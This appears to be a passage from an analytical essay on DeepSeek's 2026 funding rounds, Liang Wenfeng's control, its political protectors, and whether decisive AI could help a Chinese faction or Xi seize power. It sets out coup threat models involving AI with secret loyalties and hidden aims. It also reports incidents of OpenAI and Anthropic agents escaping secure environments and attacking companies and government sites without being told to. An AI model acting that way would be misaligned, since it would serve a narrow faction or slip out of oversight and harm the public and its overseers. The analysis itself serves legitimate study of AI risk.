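Any official who wanted an AI firm's support in a succession struggle would have to deal with its existing shareholders. DeepSeek took no outside money before 2026. By November its investors included Tencent, two state telecoms companies, a state insurer and Boyu Capital, the firm co-founded by Jiang Zemin's grandson. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave almost none of these investors voting rights.

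### Liang's terms

DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan in June. Liang invested about 20 billion of his own money, more than anyone else, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). Tencent invested about 10 billion, and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. There was earlier speculation that a state fund for the chip industry would lead the round.

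Most outside investors had to buy into DeepSeek through a partnership that Liang runs, give up their votes and promise not to sell for five years unless the company listed on a stock exchange sooner, according to Zhidx (2026), a Chinese technology site. Only the national AI industry fund, a central government investment fund, bought its shares directly and so kept its vote. But it paid only about 1 billion yuan. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) puts its stake at about 0.28 per cent, compared with 8.52 per cent for the partnership.

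A second round in October brought in about 105.5 billion yuan and valued DeepSeek at about 615.5 billion, or $92 billion. The company had wanted 50 billion. Zhidx reports that DeepSeek doubled the target partly because chip prices were rising. During the four months of the round, the price of a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million, more than five times the price in most countries. DeepSeek also wanted reserves in case the AI boom ended.

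郑 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* that the new investors also gave up their votes. Thirty-one of them joined a second partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, which owns 17.265 per cent of DeepSeek. Hangzhou Chengce, a small company 99 per cent owned by Liang, manages the partnership. It stayed in charge when the investors came in, although its share of the partnership fell from 83.33 to 0.0001 per cent.

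IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) estimates that Liang still owns 67.42 per cent of DeepSeek, directly and indirectly. Chinese law requires two thirds of the votes to change a company's articles or merge it, so he could do either alone. He also controls the votes of two partnerships that together hold roughly another quarter of the company. Jack Ma controlled Ant through a similar arrangement, which protected him from his shareholders but not from regulators.

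### How much of the money came from the state

State-owned investors supplied 27 per cent of the money in DeepSeek's October round, up from 2 per cent in June, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, as relayed by Zhidx. DeepSeek had still published no figures in late November, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026), but China's company register offers a way to check these percentages.

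The register gives each investor's share of the new partnership, which 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, lists. Tencent reportedly paid 10 billion yuan for 9.5653 per cent, so each percentage point cost about 1.05 billion. At that price the state-linked investors paid roughly these amounts:

| Investor | Share of the partnership | Implied payment, billion yuan |
|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 7.65% | 8.0 |
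| CITIC Securities | 7.65% | 8.0 |
| Fund linked to the insurer China Life | 4.78% | 5.0 |
| China Telecom | 2.87% | 3.0 |
| Two vehicles linked to the investment bank CICC | 1.91% | 2.0 |
| Fund linked to the chipmaker SMIC | 1.60% | 1.7 |
| National AI fund | Outside the partnership | 1.0 (as reported) |

The total is about 28.7 billion yuan, or 27 per cent of the round, so the reported figure is very probably right. The 27 per cent includes the SMIC-linked fund as state money; without it, the share would be just under 26 per cent. The register also suggests that the national fund bought its shares directly again. DeepSeek's registered capital rose by slightly more than the partnership's stake accounts for, and the difference fits the billion yuan that the fund reportedly paid.

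However, on these figures the state-linked investors' 27 per cent of the round amounts to about 5 per cent of DeepSeek, and the national fund, the only one of them with a vote, holds about 0.4 per cent.

The state's true share may be higher, because private funds often raise money from state bodies. Chen (2026), in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*, reports that state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 per cent of the capital committed in China's private equity market in 2025, up from just under 79 per cent in 2021. The money comes through national funds, local investment vehicles, state companies and privately managed funds. Because state money is so common in this market, a company's state investors are weak evidence of its politics, and a large AI company without any would be harder to explain.

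### What investors without votes can do

China Mobile cannot dismiss Liang, choose what DeepSeek trains or stop it from releasing a model. China Mobile may not even know what DeepSeek is working on. 杨 reports that investors received little information about the company, and that those who asked for better terms were mostly told there was no room to negotiate.

The national fund's vote is too small to change a decision. A direct shareholder in a Chinese company can ask to see its accounts and the minutes of shareholders' meetings, which gives the central government a polite way to request information. But a secret model need not appear in either the accounts or the minutes. The licensing, police and investigative powers in the table of levers are much more useful for finding one.

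Even a stake without votes gives its owner a reason to want DeepSeek to survive. If the Party centre closed the company, state investors could lose nearly 30 billion yuan, and their managers would have to explain the loss. Those managers could lobby a ministry on DeepSeek's behalf or send it business. Telecoms operators can connect it with cloud services and corporate customers (刘 2026, *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*). An operator that rented computers to DeepSeek might notice an unusual project before any regulator did, and its managers would have to decide whom to tell.

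杨 found that investors had ordinary motives, so it would be a mistake to treat the investor list as a list of Liang's political allies. Industrial companies hoped to use DeepSeek's technology, financial investors calculated their returns, and many investors wanted to support Chinese AI. Some potential investors decided to wait after adding up the taxes and fees, and one state investor stayed out because its own rules barred it from joining such a structure.

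DeepSeek also had more say over who invested than the investors had over the terms. It vetted their names and rejected one backer that several funds had wanted to bring in. Many others invested without dealing with Liang. A fund run by the investment firm Monolith put in 7.5 billion yuan, and the fund's own backers included 13 listed companies, among them a mining group and the tea and ice-cream chain Mixue.

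The shortage of shares creates an opening for corruption, because an allotment is a valuable favour that Liang could grant to a politician's relatives through somebody else's fund. Some industrial investors had to join other firms' funds first, which adds a layer between them and DeepSeek. There is no public evidence that anyone received shares as a political favour, but an investigator who wanted a case against Liang would probably start by asking who was allowed to invest and why.

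### Boyu's stake

Boyu has the most obvious political connection of the private investors. It reportedly paid 3.5 billion yuan, which fits the register, where its vehicle holds 3.3479 per cent of the partnership, or about 0.58 per cent of DeepSeek. Boyu had held its Ant shares behind several layers of companies, but this time reporters could link the vehicle to Boyu from the register.

The size of Boyu's stake suggests a standard allotment, since three other investment firms, CPE Yuanfeng, Loyal Valley and Shixiang, each hold the same percentage. Boyu also invested only in the second round, when DeepSeek was taking money from about thirty investors. If Liang had wanted to win over the Jiang family, he could have let Boyu in earlier, at a lower price. As with Ant, the published records do not show whose money Boyu invested.

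Jiang Zemin died in 2022, so a stake held by his grandson's firm, Boyu, offers less protection than it would have while he was alive. The authorities could also have objected to the stake, because Zhejiang screened investors in 2025 before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders, according to Osawa and Liu's *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded*. If the screening was still in force in 2026, provincial officials presumably knew about Boyu and let it invest.

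This is some evidence that the Party centre no longer sees Boyu as a threat, if it ever did. It is not very strong evidence, because Boyu had owned Ant shares for four years before officials reportedly complained about them.

### Who might protect the company

DeepSeek's longest-standing official supporters are in its home province, Zhejiang. China Brief's *Strategic Snapshot* (2025) describes decades of provincial, city and district government support for technology companies in Hangzhou, the provincial capital. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, are part of a heavily subsidised technology corridor there. Since 2019 Zhejiang has also run a "chain leader system", in which senior local officials work closely with the heads of industry associations.

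Local officials therefore deal regularly with technology companies. Some of them gained a more personal influence by screening investors, because they could decide who met Liang. A faction could use this access to reward its friends, much as Victor Shih thinks national leaders used bank loans. But local officials' protection, like Bo Xilai's, would not work against the central agencies.

In Beijing, DeepSeek has official recognition but no publicly known patron. In 2023 its Beijing arm became one of thirty "main drafting units" for a national data security standards plan, according to China Brief. That brought it into contact with central officials. The ministries that promote AI have an interest in DeepSeek's success, but the Cyberspace Administration would share the blame if a model it had approved produced something politically embarrassing.

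Politicians have also backed the data centres that AI companies need. Li Zhanshu, who later became Xi's chief of staff, supported early plans to build them in western China. According to China Brief, support from influential officials was probably key to making Guizhou, a southwestern province, a national hub. A firm that wanted many computers far from Beijing might find Guizhou's leaders very helpful.

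The army could also protect DeepSeek, but officers may need the company less than it would need them. Chinese researchers have already adapted Meta's published Llama model for military and security uses, despite restrictions on its use. Army units could do the same with DeepSeek's published models without signing a contract. The army also has its own AI scientists, including a major general who specialises in machine learning and leads Qiyuan Lab, an AI laboratory in Beijing.

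Many officials have reasons to help DeepSeek in ordinary times, but very few would have reasons to hide something from Xi for it. The head of a state telecoms company owes his job to the Party and could quickly lose it, whereas the company would keep its stake in DeepSeek whoever was in charge. Guo Wengui had paid Ma Jian personally, and nothing comparable has come to light at DeepSeek.

### Where their interests could diverge

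DeepSeek's plan to sell shares to the public may be the first serious test. The company has hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, an exchange for technology companies. 刘 relays reports that DeepSeek intends to apply by the end of 2026 and list in 2027, the year of the next Party congress. A listing would benefit CITIC Securities as both adviser and investor, and would release the June investors from their five-year promise.

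Security officials may be less enthusiastic, since a listing would require DeepSeek to publish much about its owners, finances and risks. As with Ant, the Party centre would also know the listing date and the shareholders, and would have to decide whether to let the listing proceed. The investigation of Chen Jining has already led two other AI companies to stop preparing their listings.

Chips could divide the investors too. DeepSeek is willing to pay very high prices for Nvidia's chips. SMIC and the memory maker CXMT, which both invested in the second round, would benefit more if DeepSeek used Chinese chips, and so would officials who have promised to make China self-reliant. If Liang thought he needed Nvidia's chips to stay ahead, he would have reason to seek a politician who could get him an exception.

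Central and local officials seem to agree on controlling AI researchers. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* reports that in 2025 officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang warned AI leaders against visiting the United States but did not formally ban it. Osawa and Liu attribute the limits on travel by DeepSeek's staff to company executives. The limits later spread to other private AI companies, and The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* notes that it is hard to tell company policy from government guidance. Liang may have wanted to please officials or to stop competitors from hiring his staff.

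No conflict between state bodies over DeepSeek has become public. The state investor that stayed out of the second round had different rules from those that joined, but that difference does not amount to a dispute. In the best documented fight over a Chinese AI company, the sale of Manus, the state opposed the company and its American buyer, and no ministry is known to have defended the sale. The agencies' bargaining over the 2023 rules on generative AI comes closer to a dispute inside the state, but those rules applied to the whole industry.

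Officials settle most of their disagreements in private, so they could be in a dispute over DeepSeek without outsiders knowing. Still, the idea that DeepSeek's backers would split in a crisis is a guess based on their different interests, and nobody has yet seen them do it.

### How far ahead DeepSeek is

DeepSeek has shown no capability that could settle a struggle for power. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro model in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the leading models. It was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

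In a struggle between Chinese politicians, DeepSeek's lead over other Chinese developers would matter more than its gap with American ones, because rivals of DeepSeek's patron could turn to another Chinese company. That lead is small and short-lived. In November 2025 CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, to be the most capable Chinese model, but five months later DeepSeek was ahead. CAISI also noted in November that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the domestic frontier.

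Investors have not treated DeepSeek as the certain winner either. It was worth about $59 billion after the June round, while its competitor Zhipu had a market value of $95 billion. Moonshot was worth $30 billion, and another developer, MiniMax, was worth $17.7 billion.

DeepSeek also publishes its main models for anyone to download. Liang could not offer a politician exclusive use of V4 Pro, because the politician's enemies could download it too. Only an unpublished model could give a patron an advantage, and tests of published models would not reveal whether DeepSeek had one.

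DeepSeek has now raised more than 150 billion yuan in two rounds, enough to attempt much more powerful AI. Liang told investors in May that the company wanted to do anything that would make AI more intelligent, and nothing else, a source told Ben Jiang of the South China Morning Post. But Moonshot, Zhipu and others are competing for the same scarce chips, and probably for many of the same researchers, so DeepSeek would find it hard to get far ahead without someone noticing its purchases or hires.

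## What a decisive AI system would change

Bo Xilai needed a police chief to run his listening system, and Hua Guofeng needed guards to arrest his rivals. AI that could do such jobs would let a politician act with fewer helpers. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which examines how a small group or even one person could use AI to seize power. They think the argument applies to autocracies as well as democracies, but most of their scenarios are American. Applying it to a Chinese firm and a Party faction is inference.

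### Fewer people to persuade

The argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. Its developer could run millions of copies at once. In April 2025, Forethought described such AI as far beyond the models of the time.

Even a dictator depends on people who could disobey. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) explains how this restrains governments. Security forces can overthrow a government that antagonises them, or stand aside while somebody else does, and they can refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both restraints. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) similarly argues that a traditional coup needs many conspirators, while a small group with highly advanced AI might manage without them.

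Plotters could succeed without replacing everybody. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains military coups as contests over expectations. Soldiers want to be on the winning side, so the plotters need each unit to believe that the others have already accepted the new leaders. A minority can win this way even if most soldiers would prefer the old leaders. Davidson thinks a tenth of an automated army might be enough if the rest did nothing during the crisis.

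A well-armed group can also fail because others expect it to lose, as Wagner did after Putin denounced its march. If AI gave a Chinese faction only more force, the faction would have the same problem as long as Xi could still denounce it on television.

### What the firm and the faction would need from each other

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could reduce the need for human supporters. One is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. AI systems trained to obey one person would carry out orders that human soldiers and civil servants can refuse or report. Forethought expects leaders to use their existing authority to push for such systems, and to face less scrutiny during a war or another emergency.

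A Chinese faction could presumably do the same on a smaller scale. Only Xi could give such an order for the whole army, but a minister or provincial Party secretary might automate part of his own organisation and present it as a cost saving. An AI system loyal to Bo would not have betrayed him as his police chief did, by bugging his household and then fleeing to a consulate. The firm would need the patron to get its system adopted, and the patron would then rely on the few engineers who maintained it instead of the many subordinates it had replaced.

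An AI system could also have a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group against its official users. Forethought considers the head of an AI company best placed to create one, because he could have the company's AI workforce pass the loyalty on to each new generation of systems until the army was using some of them. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims, though in 2025 this deception was still basic and easy to detect.

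Suppose a founder offered to sell a ministry a system that was secretly loyal to his patron. The patron could not tell whether it was loyal to him or to the founder. To find out, he would need his own AI experts, which would bring more people into the secret. This is again an inference from the premise that such loyalties are hard to detect.

The founder would also have doubts about the system. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, suggested that a company that can give its AI a hidden loyalty should worry that the AI already has hidden aims of its own. Davidson was not convinced, because the company could keep some of its tests secret from the AI and might have good evidence that the AI was safe. But he agreed that a company with this worry would be slower to deploy its systems across an army.

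Davidson also sees practical obstacles. A new testing method could reveal the loyalty years later, if a copy of the model still existed. A future army will probably use hundreds of different AI systems, and a company might find it very hard to keep secret control of them all.

The remaining change is exclusive access, which means that only a few people can use the most capable AI. A company has this from the start, while a head of state would have to intervene in the company to get it. Forethought adds that in 2025 no rule required companies to publish what their internal models could do, so executives might be able to hide their most capable models.

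Exclusive access looks like the easiest of these advantages for a Party faction to use, since no ministry or army unit has to adopt the system. A patron could ask it which colleagues would support him, or what would ruin a rival, and only the founder and a few engineers would need to know. He would need the firm's goodwill more than in the other arrangements, because ordering the company to serve him would require official powers that other people could see and contest.

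Davidson finds it unclear whether exclusive access alone would be enough for a coup. He expects its most obvious use to be advice on how to get loyal systems adopted more widely. If so, a faction that began with a private AI adviser would still need to gain control of some armed or administrative body.

### How numbers affect secrecy

A simple model illustrates why fewer helpers would matter. Suppose each of *n* conspirators independently leaks the plot with probability *q*, through betrayal, carelessness or arrest. The plot then stays secret with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. The values of *q* below are invented.

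| Chance that each person leaks | 5 people | 15 people | 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 86% | 61% |
| 5% | 77% | 46% | 8% |
| 10% | 59% | 21% | 0.5% |

At *q* = 5 per cent, cutting the group from fifty to five raises the chance of secrecy from about 8 to 77 per cent. A group of fifty would match that only if each member's chance of leaking were about 0.5 per cent. At the same *q* of 5 per cent, the roughly 40 people who knew something of the 1976 arrests would have had a 13 per cent chance of keeping the secret. Most of them knew only part of the plan and had to keep quiet for a few weeks at most, so their true *q* was presumably lower.

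Taking more time raises the risk of a leak just as adding more people does. If each person has a chance *q* of leaking in any one month, *n* people keep the secret for *t* months with probability (1 − *q*)^(*nt*). Five people who need ten months are then exactly as likely to leak as fifty who need one. A small group would lose much of its advantage if it first had to spend a year building the AI.

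The model's weakest assumption is that leaks are independent. A tapped telephone or a seized computer can expose the whole group at once, however small it is. A 50 per cent chance of such exposure cuts the probability of secrecy from 77 to 39 per cent for five people, and from 8 to 4 per cent for fifty. Replacing conspirators with AI does not reduce this shared risk, and could increase it if the system keeps records of what its users asked.

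A group can also grow with less added risk if its members would tend to leak at the same time. For example, if all the members would inform once the patron looked weak, and none would before then, adding a few more would hardly change the odds of a leak.

Guo Wengui and Ma Jian stayed allied partly because each could endanger the other. The same threat would make a founder and his patron less likely to talk, but it would not restrain an engineer who merely noticed something odd. An AI company may have hundreds of employees who are outside the plot but able to expose it, so counting only the conspirators would underestimate the risk of exposure.

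### When a founder would take the risk

A second model concerns the founder's choice between joining a patron and submitting to the Party centre. Let victory be worth *w*, let failure cost *L*, and let submission be worth *s*. If the alliance succeeds with probability *p*, its expected value is *pw* − (1 − *p*)*L*. This is greater than *s* only if

*p* > (*s* + *L*) / (*w* + *L*).

If *w* and *L* are both 100, a founder who can submit and keep a good business (*s* = 40) gains from the alliance only if its chance of success is above 70 per cent. For a founder who expects ruin anyway (*s* = −50), the threshold is 25 per cent. These numbers are invented too, but they show why a founder could refuse an offer one year and accept the same offer the next, even if neither the AI nor the patron had changed.

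The Party centre can raise the threshold by punishing plotters more harshly or by treating obedient firms better. Better treatment has more effect in this model. If the comfortable founder's submission becomes worth 50 instead of 40, the threshold rises from 70 to 75 per cent. If failure becomes ten points worse instead, the threshold rises only to about 71 per cent. Punishment matters less because it applies only if the plot fails, while a founder who submits gets *s* for certain. Jack Ma's treatment was mixed in this respect, because he lost most of his influence over Ant's future but the company survived.

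If discovery always means defeat, the two models can be combined, and the chance of success cannot be higher than the chance of secrecy. With fifty conspirators and *q* = 5 per cent, the chance of success is at most 8 per cent, so even the founder who expects ruin should refuse. With five conspirators, that founder gains if the AI system would succeed more than about a third of the time when the plot stayed secret. The comfortable founder would need it to succeed more than 90 per cent of the time.

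In these examples, AI makes an alliance worthwhile mainly for a founder who is already desperate. Real founders have other choices, such as going abroad, as Guo did, delaying, or reporting the patron and hoping for a reward. They cannot know *p* with any precision. They may also care about their families, their employees or the country, none of which appears in the formula. An alliance also depends on the patron's own calculation, with his own *w*, *L* and *s*.

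### Objections

The Party centre could cut off the firm's computing power, which is one of the main reasons to doubt that a company could prevail by itself. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company account for about 8 of those 23 percentage points. They are less likely because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. The figures cover the whole world and rest largely on the author's intuition, but the reasoning applies especially in China, where the state owns a growing share of the computing infrastructure.

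A patron would be useful to the firm because he could hide its AI system from the government. *AI Behind Closed Doors* warns that governments know little about AI systems that companies use only internally, and that this allows plotters to act secretly and quickly. China's compulsory registration and testing also exclude models that a firm keeps for its own use.

Once the centre found out, the patron would have to delay the order to disconnect the firm or have the system running elsewhere. Copying the model to a few hidden servers would preserve it but lose most of its power, because Forethought's scenarios rely on enormous numbers of copies working at once. Running that many copies requires large data centres, which are hard to hide and easy to switch off. The objection is therefore strong if the plot needs months after discovery, but weaker if it needs only a few days.

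A patron in the Party-state might copy the model and then discard the firm. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, said in *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026) that the leading developers' security is too weak to rule out the theft of a very powerful system or the methods for building it. He was talking about American companies, and there is little reason to expect a Chinese company to be safer from its own country's police.

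The founder would have some protection while AI was improving quickly, since a copied model would soon be out of date and the patron would want the next one. He would have much less after the victory. If there is an even chance that the patron then turns on him, and this would be as bad as defeat, the expected value of victory falls from 100 to zero. The founder facing ruin would then need a 50 per cent chance of success instead of 25, and the comfortable founder should refuse even if success were certain.

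This is a good reason for a founder to stay out of such alliances. It is less reassuring for the Party centre, because an official who stole the system and could run it with a few technicians would need to keep even fewer people quiet.

Other politicians might have similar AI. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another. The leading Chinese developers are also close together, and DeepSeek publishes its main models. Forethought accepts that if everyone had the same capabilities, people could keep one another in check and a small group would find it hard to take over.

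A lead of a few months could matter far more if AI began to speed up its own development, because the leader might gain several years' worth of progress in that time. A rival with access to a comparable model would also benefit only if he knew he was in a fight and used the model to defend himself. Even so, as of late 2026, the best reason to think that no Chinese firm could give a patron a decisive advantage is that none has a large enough lead over its Chinese competitors.

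The Party centre could use AI to look for plots. Cotra compares this to police needing cars to catch criminals in cars. The centre can combine telephone, travel and bank records that no faction could collect, and an AI system could search them for unusual contacts between a founder and an official. In the first model, this is the shared risk of detection, which even a smaller group faces.

But if the centre got its AI from the plotters' own firm, the system might have a secret loyalty to them and leave them out of its results. Using several suppliers and comparing their results would help, as Forethought recommends for military AI. The official who ran the search for Xi would also become very powerful. Most Party officials have clients and many have taken gifts, so the system would find a great many suspicious relationships, and this official could decide which ones to pass on.

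On balance, the centre probably gains more from this kind of AI than a faction does, because it has more data, can search openly, and needs only one good lead.

### An alliance with Xi himself

Xi is the official most likely to use a decisive AI system. This would be a separate danger from a firm allying with a faction, because it would strengthen the Party centre instead of dividing it. By nonplus's estimate, more than half of the risk comes from scenarios involving a national leader. The most likely of these are an autocracy pulling ahead of democratic countries in AI and an elected leader working with one of the top AI developers.

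Davidson told AXRP that countries such as China and Russia are at very large risk of what he calls an executive coup, in which a leader already in office removes the remaining checks on his power. Their leaders are at least halfway through that process. He conceded that in China it might look more like a strengthening of the present system than a coup.

Xi would not need to keep such a project secret. He could tell the army and the police that their AI must obey the chairman of the Central Military Commission, and most officials would find it hard to say what was improper about that. The secrecy model therefore does not apply to him. Much of the founder's dilemma does not apply either, because a founder who cooperated would be submitting to the Party centre and might be well paid for it.

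The results could last a long time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a dictator who builds an army and police force of drones and robots that obey him completely and can suppress any uprising. Xi now has to let trusted subordinates recommend police chiefs and generals, who then owe those subordinates favors. If he could replace enough of these people with AI, new factions would be much harder to form.

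The transition might nevertheless be dangerous for Xi. Officials who saw that he would soon be able to do without them would, like the founder who expects ruin, have reason to accept worse odds. An announced date for automating a security force could work like the date by which Wagner's fighters had to sign with the defence ministry. If this speculation is right, an alliance against Xi would be most tempting shortly before it became impossible.

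The system also wouldn't settle what happens when Xi dies. If it obeyed only him, it would be unclear who could give it orders once he fell ill, and the candidates would include the officials who relayed his instructions and the engineers who maintained it. If it obeyed whoever held his office, winning that office would become even more valuable.

### What AI hackers did in 2026

Of the relevant abilities, hacking developed most visibly in 2026. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) reports that by March Anthropic had found that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation state. In April the company announced Project Glasswing to try to prevent a cybersecurity crisis. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien campaign against the development of superhuman AI, but the incidents that followed support their description.

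In July, AI agents that OpenAI was running internally attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, report that the agents had communicated and worked together beforehand, and that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure environments and broken into companies. OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had also accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission mid-year. The company had not noticed at the time, according to Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*.

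These attacks make it more believable that AI could give a faction access to its rivals' computers. They are much weaker evidence that it could decide a power struggle. Controlling an army's communications is much harder than reaching a government website, and a system that broke into a Chinese leader's telephone might find little there, for the same reasons that limited Bo's wiretaps.

If OpenAI's agents could attack another company without being told to, a founder who planned to use such a system secretly could not be sure that his own agents would stay within a patron's instructions. An unplanned attack on a ministry outside the patron's control would bring in investigators who did not know about the plot.

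All these systems were American. If the eight-month gap that CAISI measured in April 2026 also holds for hacking, a Chinese company could have a model comparable to Mythos by about the end of 2026. Such a model would still fall well short of decisive AI, especially once banks, ministries and telecoms companies had used similar models to find and fix their weaknesses.

### When decisive AI might exist

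Forecasts of when much stronger AI will arrive differ by more than a decade. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has one of the shortest timelines. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) predicts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This means an AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

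Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI was responsible for around 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, they had put the chance of so large an effect by November at less than 4 per cent, even in their most aggressive model. They published quickly and say their modelling may contain errors, but doubt these would change the main conclusions.

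Christiano similarly estimates about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. Patel, who interviewed him for a podcast, summarised this as AI powerful enough to overthrow the government. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, that there is about a 20 per cent chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put that chance above 50 per cent in the same discussion. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

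Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself without many more chips or much more data. Kokotajlo thinks that automating AI research would more likely than not speed it up a great deal, and that AI's remaining weaknesses would then disappear fairly quickly. Erdil thinks there is not enough evidence to be confident of that. The dispute also matters for a Chinese faction, because one firm might pull ahead of its competitors before anyone noticed if software can improve itself rapidly on a fixed number of chips, whereas its purchases would reveal its progress if it needed ever more of them.

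None of these dates is a forecast for decisive AI in China. Hacking and surveillance alone might decide a close contest before AI surpassed experts at everything, while an army would take years to automate even if the software were ready. Chinese companies are also behind American ones, though perhaps not for long. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and maybe the model itself. In that case, the first Chinese official with access to such a system might work for an intelligence agency and need a private firm only for its chips and engineers.

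The date a decisive AI appears would affect which political struggle it could be used in. If the AI Futures Project is right, it might appear around the Party congress in the second half of 2027, when Xi is expected to seek a fourth term and can still denounce a rival to the whole country. If Erdil's median is right, Xi will be 87 when it appears, and the contest to succeed him may already be over.
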